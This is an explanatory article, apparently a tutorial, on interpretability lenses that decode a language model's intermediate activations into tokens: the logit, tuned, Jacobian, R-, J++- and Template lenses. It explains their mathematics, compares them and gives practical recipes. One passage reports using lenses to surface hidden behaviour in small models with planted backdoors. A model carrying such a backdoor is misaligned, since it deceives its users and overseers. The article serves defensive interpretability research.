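# Reading a language model's intermediate activations with the logit lens and its successors, and testing what the readings capture

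## What a lens reads, and what a reading can mean

A lens is a method that turns a language model's internal numbers into words. The model computes its answer in many steps, and only the last produces text. The earlier steps produce activations, long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. A lens takes the activation at a chosen intermediate point and returns a ranked list of words or a short phrase. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use lenses to look for information that a model uses but doesn't write down.

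A lens that ranks a vocabulary will rank it for any activation, even a random one, so there is always a top-ranked word. Interpreting that word is harder and takes some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer.

### From a prompt to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced one of the newer lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The paper includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which a capable model continues with "8". A person would reach that answer by first thinking of "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

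The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has its own starting vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. This design is called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) present in *Speech and Language Processing* as the standard architecture for large language models.

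A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, which is how the vector at "is" can come to depend on "legs" and "webs". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and the retrieval of stored facts often happens there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a position is a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in full. In shortened notation:

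$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are the updates from each layer so far. This sum is the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. The description of it as a shared channel comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

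After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "is" into a next token. It first normalizes the vector, which mostly means rescaling it, and then multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's score, or logit, and it is large when the vector points the same way as the row. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each of them and dividing each result by their sum. The relative probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. In the spider prompt, "8" should have the largest logit. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

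A model computes a vector for each token position at each layer, so the vectors form a grid. If each word of the spider prompt is one token, its eleven tokens produce 528 vectors in a 48-layer model. The model predicts the next token from one of them, the vector at the last layer and last position. A lens can decode any of the others. A readout is the tokens or text that a lens produces for one layer and one token position.

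### Decoding before the last layer

An earlier layer's vector is the same sum up to that layer. It has the same dimension as the final vector, so the unembedding can take it as input too. The pseudonymous blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. The method applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding to an earlier layer's vector. The result is roughly the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

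The logit lens produced words that made sense, though very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave guesses with at least the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, and the ranking was often close to its final form long before the last layer. The test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at earlier layers and a comma at the last layer (the true continuation was "billion"). After "an aut", it gave "oreceptor" early on and the correct "oregressive" later.

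After the first layer of GPT-2, the decoded distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. This was less expected, since one might think the layers would shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. Commenters on the post suggested measuring distance from the input as well, and the change then looked less abrupt. Many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

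One of the post's examples shows how reading any lens at a single position can mislead. The text contained "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". At the position where it made that prediction, though, the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. The model had evidently kept the word in some form, because it copied it. The word was most likely kept at its first mention, where it stayed unusually well preserved through the layers and attention could fetch it late. Someone reading only the final position at a middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the word.

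As nostalgebraist pointed out, nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the logit lens will work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, but the unembedding would turn its intermediate vectors into gibberish. In practice, coordinates tend to persist from layer to layer, so an early vector partly shares those of the last. This is partly because each layer adds to its input, which makes it easier to leave a vector's coordinates alone than to change them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

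Where a network applies normalization also affects whether the logit lens works. Many transformers normalize the copy of the vector that enters each part of a layer and leave the stream itself unchanged. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess-playing network that instead normalizes the stream at every layer. The plain logit lens doesn't work there without an extension.

Barez and colleagues warn that, even in an ordinary language model, intermediate vectors may be organised very differently from the ones the output layer expects. If so, the unembedding is the wrong way to translate them into tokens. Later lenses fit a correction for each layer.

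### Looking for what the model never writes

The 2020 readings tracked predictions, so on the spider prompt they would show the layer at which "8" becomes the top prediction. In the newer work, researchers look for "spider". Gurnee and colleagues describe the words their lens finds as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token", which is a much stronger claim than that a readout tracks the model's prediction.

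Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, gives a decent argument from first principles that something of the kind must be there to find. The residual stream is the bottleneck between one layer and the next. If a model computes (3 + 4) × 2 in the natural two steps, the 7 must be in the stream between them. Nanda expects it to be there as a direction, meaning that the amount of the concept present corresponds to how far the activation extends along some fixed vector. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds well for many concepts and fails for some. He also expects the direction to be the same from prompt to prompt, because many parts of the network produce the concept and many use it. Programmers give a widely used function one stable interface for the same reason.

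Nanda offers a best guess at why the direction for an unspoken "spider" would be related to the row for "spider" in the unembedding. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", models retrieve facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the text has revealed that the question concerns sport, so "basketball" and "Chicago" are both added to the residual stream there. The model stores "basketball" for later in this sentence, but in other sentences "basketball" is the next word. Using one direction for both purposes is more efficient, and it makes the stored concept line up with the output token. This would explain why a method built for reading predictions might also pick up other concepts. It also suggests looking for "spider" at "webs", where the prompt first makes clear which animal it means, as well as at the end of the prompt.

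The argument assumes that the model takes the two steps. A network might instead have learned to associate webs and legs directly with 8, without representing "spider" as an intermediate step. Which of these happens is an empirical question for each model and prompt.

People look for three kinds of things in these readouts. The first is concepts the model has recognized in its input, such as a bug in a piece of code, or what a protein does, given only its sequence. The second is intermediate values that the model must compute to reach its answer but does not write, such as "spider", or 21 and 42 in "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7". The third is task instructions, such as which language to answer in, whether to repeat or change an earlier choice, or what to concentrate on while doing something else. For example, Gurnee and colleagues tell a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies out a sentence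 about a painting.

Some of these are easier to check than others. For an intermediate value, a researcher can write down the expected word before looking. For a recognized concept, there is often no known correct answer, and with dozens of layers and a list of tokens at each, some fitting word will usually turn up. Instructions pose a different problem, because the expected word tends to be in the prompt already.

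### What a reading leaves open

Suppose a lens applied at the final "is", at a middle layer, ranked "spider", "animal", "webs" and "8" near the top. (The list is invented, but an ordinary readout can be just as mixed.) The four words would mean quite different things, so calling them all the model's thoughts would be misleading.

"Spider" would be held content, the item or value that later computation works on, if later layers use it to compute the number of legs. "Animal," "counting" and "question" would be descriptions, which are words about the task, the category or the act of thinking rather than the item itself. "Webs" would be an echo, a word that ranks high because it appears in the prompt. "8" would be the coming output, the token the model is about to write.

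The first question is whether the information is present at all. A high rank is evidence that it is, but the lens itself can contribute to the result. *Week 1*, the opening tutorial of Northeastern's course on interpretability, sets this as a problem for students. When a model translates from French to Chinese, the logit lens often finds English words in the middle layers. It may be that the model uses English as an intermediate step, or that the unembedding, which was trained mostly on English text, turns almost any vector into English words.

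A word's absence from a lens's readings is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the information. As the "plasma" case shows, we can miss information by looking at the wrong position. The information may also be in a format that the lens cannot decode, or no single token may name it. The same problem arises with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that people often take a probe's failure to mean that the property is absent, and that even a probe's success supports weaker conclusions than it seems to.

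Information can also be present in a model's activations without the model using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of its five principles, and distinguishes all the information an observer could decode from the part that downstream computation uses. In the Jordan example, "Chicago" is in the stream at "Jordan", and a good lens might well find it there, but it has no bearing on which sport he plays. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never access. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains these methods to non-experts, includes a warning that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

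Testing whether the model uses what a lens decodes requires changing the activation and seeing what happens to the answer. For instance, one can exchange "spider" for "ant" inside the model and check whether the answer changes from 8 to 6. Barez and colleagues classify the logit lens as correlational, which means it shows at most that information can be recovered from the activation, not that the model uses it.

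The word alone is not enough to tell which role it plays. If the prompt were "The animal that spins webs is the", "spider" would be the word the model is about to output. If it were "The number of legs on a spider is", "spider" could be an echo, held content, or both. The original prompt is useful because "spider" appears in neither its text nor its answer. Where a researcher cannot keep the word out of the prompt, a contrast may help. Gurnee and colleagues use a prompt that names two strategies, "repeat" and "switch", only one of which suits the situation. An echo should bring up both words about equally, whereas a decision should favour one.

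Descriptions are harder to rule out than echoes or coming outputs because a description, like held content, can be missing from both the prompt and the answer. In the citrus task, "orange" would be the held item and "thinking" would describe what the model is doing with it. A reader who expects hidden thoughts will find either word convincing. Changing the activation does not automatically distinguish held content from a description. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role, since an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. If removing the direction for "animal" changes the answer, the direction matters, but later layers may have been using it to look up a number of legs, or removing it may have damaged the model's representation of the question.

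## Choosing and fitting a lens that reads single tokens

Whether "spider" turns up in a readout depends on the lens as well as on the activation. The main lenses for single tokens share one formula and differ in how they translate a middle-layer vector into the final layer's coordinates:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final normalization and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Each layer has its own square matrix $M_\ell$, which translates $h_\ell$.

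### Three ways to translate

The logit lens uses the identity matrix for $M_\ell$, so there is nothing to fit. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that Belrose and colleagues found that it fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. On other models, its readouts from early layers were unreliable and biased towards certain tokens.

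Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy in 2023. It replaces $M_\ell h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, using a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and bias vector $b_\ell$. Training runs the model on ordinary text with its weights frozen and uses gradient descent to adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, minimizing the KL divergence between the lens's distribution over tokens and the model's final distribution at the same position. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

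The J-lens gets its matrix from calculus instead. If one nudges a single number in the vector at layer $\ell$, the numbers in the final-layer vectors change a little, at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these slopes. A transformer isn't linear, so the table differs from prompt to prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues average it:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

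Here $y_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at position $t'$. The average runs over source positions $t$, target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and a corpus of ordinary text. Averaging is meant to separate what a direction generally disposes the model to output from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used Jacobians to build maps for single relations, such as a "plays instrument" map from Miles Davis to the trumpet. The J-lens uses a Jacobian to map the whole path to the output. Multiplying the unembedding by $J_\ell$ gives one direction per token, called a J-lens vector, and a token's score is roughly the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation.

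The average covers slopes only up to the final residual stream, before normalization. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that this differs from averaging the slopes of the logits, because the slope of the normalization step changes with the context.

Fitting a J-lens needs no labels and no training. For each prompt, the procedure runs the model and stores the activations. It then picks one of the $d$ numbers in the final-layer vector, sets its gradient to 1 at every position and runs backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients through a network. Each backward pass fills in one row of every layer's matrix, so $d$ passes complete all the matrices for that prompt. Finally, the procedure averages over source positions and then over prompts.

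Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. The code sums because the gradient enters at every position at once. If every pair of positions counts equally and all prompts have the same length, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the final normalization removes. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) defines the lens with the sum and applies it to Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer.

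### A three-token example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "spider", "eight" and "the", whose unembedding rows are $e_1 = (1,0,0)$, $e_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $e_3 = (0,0,1)$. We leave out normalization and look at only one position. Suppose also that a middle layer stores the concept of a spider along $e_3$. When the text is a question about how many legs a spider has, the activation at that layer is $h = (0,0,2)$.

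The remaining layers take the component $a$ along $e_3$ and move it to $e_1$, where the unembedding can read it as "spider". If $a$ is above 1, they also look up the number of legs and add $3(a-1)$ along $e_2$. The final vector for $h$ is therefore $(2,3,0)$, and the model answers "eight". Suppose also that $a$ is 2 in one text out of a hundred, always a question about legs, and 0 in the rest.

The logit lens leaves $h$ alone and reads "the", which is wrong in an uninteresting way.

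The tuned lens has to reproduce a final vector of $(0,0,0)$ when $a$ is 0 and $(2,3,0)$ when $a$ is 2. A map that turns each unit along $e_3$ into $(1, 1.5, 0)$ does both exactly, so training would not change it, and the lens reads out "eight".

The J-lens requires the slope in each text. Where $a$ is 0, a small nudge stays far below the threshold for the lookup, so the slope is $(1,0,0)$. Where $a$ is 2, the lookup is already running, and the slope is $(1,3,0)$. The average over a hundred texts is $(1, 0.03, 0)$, so the map sends $e_3$ almost exactly to $e_1$, and the readout is "spider".

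| Lens | One unit along $e_3$ becomes | Score of "spider" | Score of "eight" | Score of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuned lens | (1, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| J-lens | (1, 0.03, 0) | 2 | 0.06 | 0 |

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda gives a similar explanation of why Jacobians work better than regression. Given an intermediate activation that represents basketball, regression predicts where the model will end up, including whatever later layers usually compute from basketball. The Jacobian measures which outputs would become more likely if the representation of basketball were infinitesimally stronger on an arbitrary prompt. A change that small doesn't trigger further processing, so mostly the concept itself reaches the output.

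The averaging matters as much as the derivative. A lens built only from the derivative in the spider text would score "eight" at 6 and "spider" at 2, skipping ahead to "eight" even more than the tuned lens does. The J-lens avoids this because it averages over a corpus that is mostly unrelated to spiders' legs.

Regression can skip ahead even without a threshold, because the final vector depends on what attention brings in from other positions, and the tuned lens reads only one position. If "eight" appeared earlier in every text about spiders and the model copied it from there, the regression would still learn to map the spider direction to "eight". The derivative wouldn't, because it measures the effect of changing one vector while the rest of the context stays fixed.

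### When the averaged derivative is a regression too

There is a mathematical result that seems to undercut all this. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best least-squares fit. Writing $f(h)$ for the average of the present and later final-layer vectors, as a function of the activation:

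$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

This follows from Stein's lemma, which uses integration by parts to rewrite the average slope of a function in terms of the function's values and the slope of the density of $h$. When $h$ is Gaussian, the resulting expression involves the covariance between $h$ and the function's values.

If $a$ in the three-token model varies as a Gaussian with mean 1 instead of jumping between 0 and 2, half the texts are above the threshold, the average slope is $(1, 1.5, 0)$, and the J-lens reads "eight" as well. So the argument for Jacobians depends on how concepts are distributed. It works if a concept is missing from most text and strong where it occurs, which is what many interpretability researchers expect.

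Real activations are far from Gaussian. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the Gaussian argument because some features in transformers take extreme values much more often than a Gaussian allows, and a few activations are much larger than all the others. Yan and colleagues do derive the correction for the non-Gaussian case. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, they find that both this correction and the error from approximating a nonlinear network with a linear map shrink towards the last layers.

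They treat the correction as a bias and use it to explain why the J-lens reads poorly in early layers. That is reasonable for predicting the model's later states, but it seems the wrong view for finding intermediate values. In the three-token model, the "bias" is the whole difference between reading "spider" and reading "eight".

### What the average discards

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. In all four open models that Ostrow and colleagues examined, the averaged matrix stretched its input directions in a visibly different pattern from the individual matrices. They then worked out which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

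$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

$a(v)$ is the average size of the change in the final layer per unit of a small nudge along $v$. The factor $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the share of that change left after averaging over later token positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ is the share left after averaging over contexts. Both shares lie between 0 and 1.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't be tested, but it shows what a J-lens will miss. Suppose a nudge along some direction pushes the output towards "eight" in half of all contexts and equally far away from it in the other half. The model uses the direction every time, but $\rho_c$ is 0 and the lens doesn't detect it. Something similar happens to information whose effect changes quickly from token to token. Ostrow and colleagues give word type as an example and contrast it with a document's topic, which stays the same.

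Their measurements on held-out text fit the account. The strongest J-lens directions score highest on all three factors, and scores fall steadily as the directions get weaker. Directions from standard methods such as principal component analysis show much less of this ordering. They also propose a family of variants, the ω-J-lenses, which weight the later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency $\omega$ before averaging. Setting $\omega$ to 0 gives the plain average over later positions, and higher values should pick out faster-changing information. The evidence for this so far comes from a small synthetic task, so the variants aren't yet a practical choice for a language model.

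### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to compute a known single-token word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover two-step facts, translation-like tasks, passages that suggest a concept, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes, and misspelled words. The researchers chose one token position in advance and counted the word as recovered if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. The summary score combines the results for many values of $k$, and a lens that always ranked the word first would score 1.

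The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its margin over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and for passages that call a concept to mind, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last. It is trained to predict the next token, which for the passages and the rhymes is only a period or a line break, so it recovered almost nothing there.

Counting a hit at any layer favours the J-lens, because a lens whose top tokens change from layer to layer has more chances to succeed than one that gives the same answer throughout. The size of the tuned lens's deficit is therefore partly due to the scoring.

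The individual readouts do show the tuned lens skipping ahead, though. On a prompt that asks for the colour of a planet, the J-lens reads "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. The tuned lens reads "red" from layer 38 onwards (Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth). The logit lens finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens gives mostly noise throughout, while the J-lens produces a sensible sequence of concepts. These examples were picked to illustrate how the other two lenses fail, so they are weak evidence of how often those failures happen.

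A lens can also rank the right word highly without finding the direction the model uses. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word disturbed the model's answers about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one intermediate word for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often than swapping along the other two lenses' directions, in models of three sizes. These results are stronger evidence than the rankings because listing many plausible words doesn't improve a lens's result on these tests.

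The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's own next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens is the worst of the three through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's poor prediction a strength. It is consistent with the J-lens showing what the model currently represents instead of what it will output, but a lens that captured no information would also predict poorly.

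In the first third of the network, none of the three lenses gives meaningful readouts, though the tuned lens predicts the model's output far better than the logit lens. Their directions for tokens are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.9, and the tuned lens's learned bias $b_\ell$ accounts for almost all of the difference in prediction. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias, the two lenses' readouts became nearly identical. The bias is the same for every input, so at these depths the tuned lens's advantage comes from favoring common tokens. Anyone who uses a tuned lens to plot how early a model reaches its answer should check how much of the curve the bias alone would produce.

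Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B with new prompts. The results replicated for the multilingual prompts and the misspelled words. The scores for the passages looked poor, but the test accepted only one correct word and related words often ranked high, so Nanda counts that result as a success. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda thinks experimental error or a less capable model could explain this, and both explanations are plausible. Still, only results from Anthropic's models support the J-lens's advantage on those two sets.

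### Later tokens, frozen attention and other choices

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens corrects for the change of coordinates between layers and counts effects on later tokens as well as on the present one. To separate these two differences, Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a version restricted to $t' = t$, which excludes effects across positions, and another restricted to $t' > t$.

The versions restricted to the present token do only mildly better than the logit lens at recovering intermediates, and Nanda concludes that the full version does better because it counts later tokens. The Michael Jordan example suggests why this may be so. "Basketball" is rarely the next word after "Jordan" but is quite likely to come up soon afterwards, so a nudge towards "basketball" at that position mostly affects later predictions. Nanda also reports the authors' finding that even present-token Jacobians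 gave better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers. The test may miss this advantage because an intermediate often persists into late layers, where the logit lens can pick it up.

Yan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, with less clear results. They fitted J-lenses on 200 text passages and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate appeared in the top ten tokens. They also fitted a lens using only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians, reasoning that the rest mainly add noise.

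| Prompts | All pairs | Same position only | Later positions only | Strongest fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.20 | 6.36 |
| Two-step facts | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 | 16.35 |
| Multilingual | 40.07 | 33.61 | 30.44 | 48.40 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 | 17.36 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 18.84 | 16.91 | 21.13 |
| Typos | 14.40 | 16.11 | 10.78 | 19.03 |
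| Average | 18.71 | 17.07 | 15.02 | 22.14 |

The results for two-step facts match Nanda's account. Dropping the same-position effects loses no readings, while dropping the effects on later positions loses a fifth of them. Arithmetic shows the reverse, with later positions adding almost nothing and finding half as much on their own. The experiment doesn't compare against the logit lens, and it measures how widely an intermediate shows up, not whether a lens finds it at all. So it doesn't refute the claim about later tokens, but it suggests that their importance depends a good deal on the task.

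Keeping only the strongest fifth of pairs raised the average by 18 percent. This change is easy to make and worth trying, though the figures come from one model in what Yan and colleagues call work in progress.

Another choice is whether to freeze attention's queries and keys when computing the Jacobian. An attention head uses queries and keys to determine which earlier positions to draw on, and values to copy information from them. A small change to an activation can affect both which positions the head draws on and what it copies. Gurnee and colleagues tried freezing the queries and keys so that the Jacobian reflects only what the heads copy. This can make removing the resulting directions affect the model's output more, but it made little difference to recovering intermediates.

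The other choices matter even less. Computing the Jacobians up to the second-to-last layer instead of the last gives slightly better readouts, perhaps because the last layer specializes in calibrating the next-token prediction and adds noise. Gurnee and colleagues use the second-to-last layer by default for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's main test model. Taking the mean of the Jacobians across prompts worked at least as well as taking the median, even though the Jacobians of individual prompts are sometimes heavy-tailed. Leaving out the first several tokens of each prompt, or positions where the next token is punctuation, brought no meaningful improvement.

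### The R-lens and the J++-lens

Backpropagation from the last layer to an early one passes through dozens of nonlinear steps, and errors can build up. The R-lens, which Blank and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the backward pass to limit this but keeps the J-lens's formula and averaging. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, describes the R-lens as reading earlier layers more cleanly than the J-lens.

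The model card *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* lists the three changes for an ordinary model, each of which treats a quantity as constant when computing slopes.

The R-lens's simplest change is to treat the scaling factor in normalization as fixed during the backward pass. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalized version, so the true slope through a normalization step is zero in the direction the vector already points. Without the change, the backward pass would lose the signal for whatever the vector mainly represents.

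The R-lens also replaces the slope of SiLU, the MLP's activation function, with the ratio of its output to its input. SiLU multiplies its input $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$, and this factor is the ratio the R-lens uses. At $z = -2$ the factor is about 0.12, but the true slope is about −0.09, because the factor shrinks as $z$ falls. The MLP also multiplies two signals together. An ordinary derivative attributes the full product to each signal, while the R-lens attributes half to each.

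None of this alters the model's forward pass, so a J-lens and an R-lens fitted on the same prompts form a matched pair. But the R-lens's matrix is no longer an average of true slopes, so one can't strictly describe its readouts as the effect of a small change. Its directions need testing by intervention as much as any other lens's.

Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs, need further adjustments. For two such models, the model card's R-lens is the version that gave the best readings among several its makers tried, so a comparison with the plain J-lens on those models is somewhat biased in the R-lens's favour.

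The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) combines the same kind of backward pass with a more selective average. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each one. The final matrix is a weighted sum:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The fitting procedure chooses the weights so that the lens recovers known intermediates, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. Reading an activation takes no more compute than with the J-lens, because the fitted lens is also one matrix per layer.

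This makes the J++-lens the only Jacobian-based lens here that needs labelled examples. The fitting partly guarantees a good score on similar examples, so a different kind of task is a fairer test. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the directions that fine-tuning had added to the weights of small models with planted backdoors, and decoded them into tokens. The J++-lens ranked words for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The plain J-lens improved the ranking at the typical layer in 10 of them, but seldom improved the ranking over all layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in layer after layer. Someone using a J-lens would benefit from identifying the tokens that appear regardless of the prompt and discounting them.

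### Cost and practical choices

Nearly all the computation a J-lens needs goes into fitting it. Fitting takes one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream. Qwen 3.6 27B has 5,120 dimensions, so fitting its lens on the 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens that Gurnee and colleagues use would take about five million backward passes, which in practice run in batches.

When the number of prompts used for fitting was varied from 1 to 1,000, the J-lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10, and more prompts brought modest gains. Nanda calls 10 prompts almost as good as 1,000 and a single one "pretty respectable". The result is less surprising given that a 128-token prompt already contains 8,256 pairs of a source position and a target at the same or a later position.

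Nanda's replication used 25 prompts, or 128,000 backward passes. To test scale, the team also fitted a lens to the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Fitting it with 4 prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The lens did reasonably well in tests, though Nanda says the team did not check it very hard. For still larger models, the main difficulty would be running a backward pass at all.

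A reasonable starting point is the recipe used for the lenses on the *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* card. It uses 25 prompts of general text, takes slopes up to the second-to-last layer, and excludes the first 4 positions because their activations are unusually large. Gurnee and colleagues' published code similarly skips the first 16 positions, because the first tokens of a text attract attention whatever they are. Nanda recommends checking any new lens on intermediates the model is known to be able to compute, and found that a coding agent with access to the paper could do most of the implementation.

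Anyone who needs only a few tokens can compute each token's J-lens vector with one backward pass per prompt, by backpropagating that token's unembedding row instead of going through all the dimensions. For the opposite question of where a single direction at layer $\ell$ ends up in the final layer, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses a method that also takes a constant number of passes.

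Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, has ready-made J-lenses for many open models, so no fitting is necessary for those models. Reading an activation with a J-lens takes only one more matrix multiplication than with the logit lens, so when a ready-made J-lens exists, saving effort or computation is little reason to prefer the logit lens.

If no fitted lens is available, the plain logit lens is often enough. Its readouts increasingly agree with the J-lens's from around layer 62 on Gurnee and colleagues' scale, and in the last few layers all the lenses converge on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice and say that, where it works, it captures much of the same content as the J-lens. It suits a first look at a new model, or reading an intermediate value that persists into the later layers. It is a poor choice for tracing where a value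 first appears, and an empty readout from the middle layers is very weak evidence that a value is absent.

The tuned lens has a narrower use. It gives the best estimate of how early one can predict the model's output, provided one allows for the bias. For unspoken intermediates, Gurnee and colleagues found that it added nothing to the other two. The R-lens is worth fitting alongside a J-lens when the early layers matter, since the two can share prompts and take about the same compute to fit.

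All of these lenses can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary. If the intermediate is "photosynthesis", which spans several tokens, the J-lens at best returns the fragment "phot", and a better estimate of the Jacobian won't change that.

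## Reading out phrases and sentences

Many ordinary concepts have the same problem as "photosynthesis". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give Llama-3.1-8B a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole", which takes two tokens. At layer 24 the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee" or "blackmail". Numbers have the same problem in models that split them into digits, because "4" could be the number 4 or the start of 42 or 4,000.

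Whether a word has its own token can depend on whether a space comes before it. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, point out that Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, has a single token for "bicycle" after a space but otherwise splits the word into "b" and "icycle". They therefore read a concept through a set of tokens instead of its name alone, and their interventions generally had stronger effects with larger sets.

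The J-lens doesn't extend easily to phrases. The probability of writing "black hole" is the probability of "black" times the probability of "hole" after "black". Getting a gradient for the second factor requires sampling the first token and running the model again. Averaging the vectors for the two words is much easier, but it gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging J-lens scores over a word's tokens doesn't help recover the word.

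### A list prepared in advance

The Template Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in an appendix, finds a direction for a whole word by looking at what the model's activations have in common when it is about to say that word. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, without ever using it. The model under study reads these passages, and the procedure averages its activations at the last position. With $\mu_w$ for this average and $\mu$ for the average over the passages for all words, the template for word $w$ at layer $\ell$ is

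$$t_w(\ell) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\big(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell)\big)$$

The subtraction leaves what is particular to passages leading up to $w$. $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance of the activations, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot whatever the next word is. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable. A template works like a J-lens vector. Its dot product with an activation is the word's score, and one can also use it in a coordinate swap, which exchanges an activation's coordinates along two directions.

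If activations were Gaussian, the template would approximate a J-lens vector, by Stein's lemma. In practice it is a linear predictor of the model's output, like the tuned lens, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it too sometimes gives the model's answer prematurely, in early layers.

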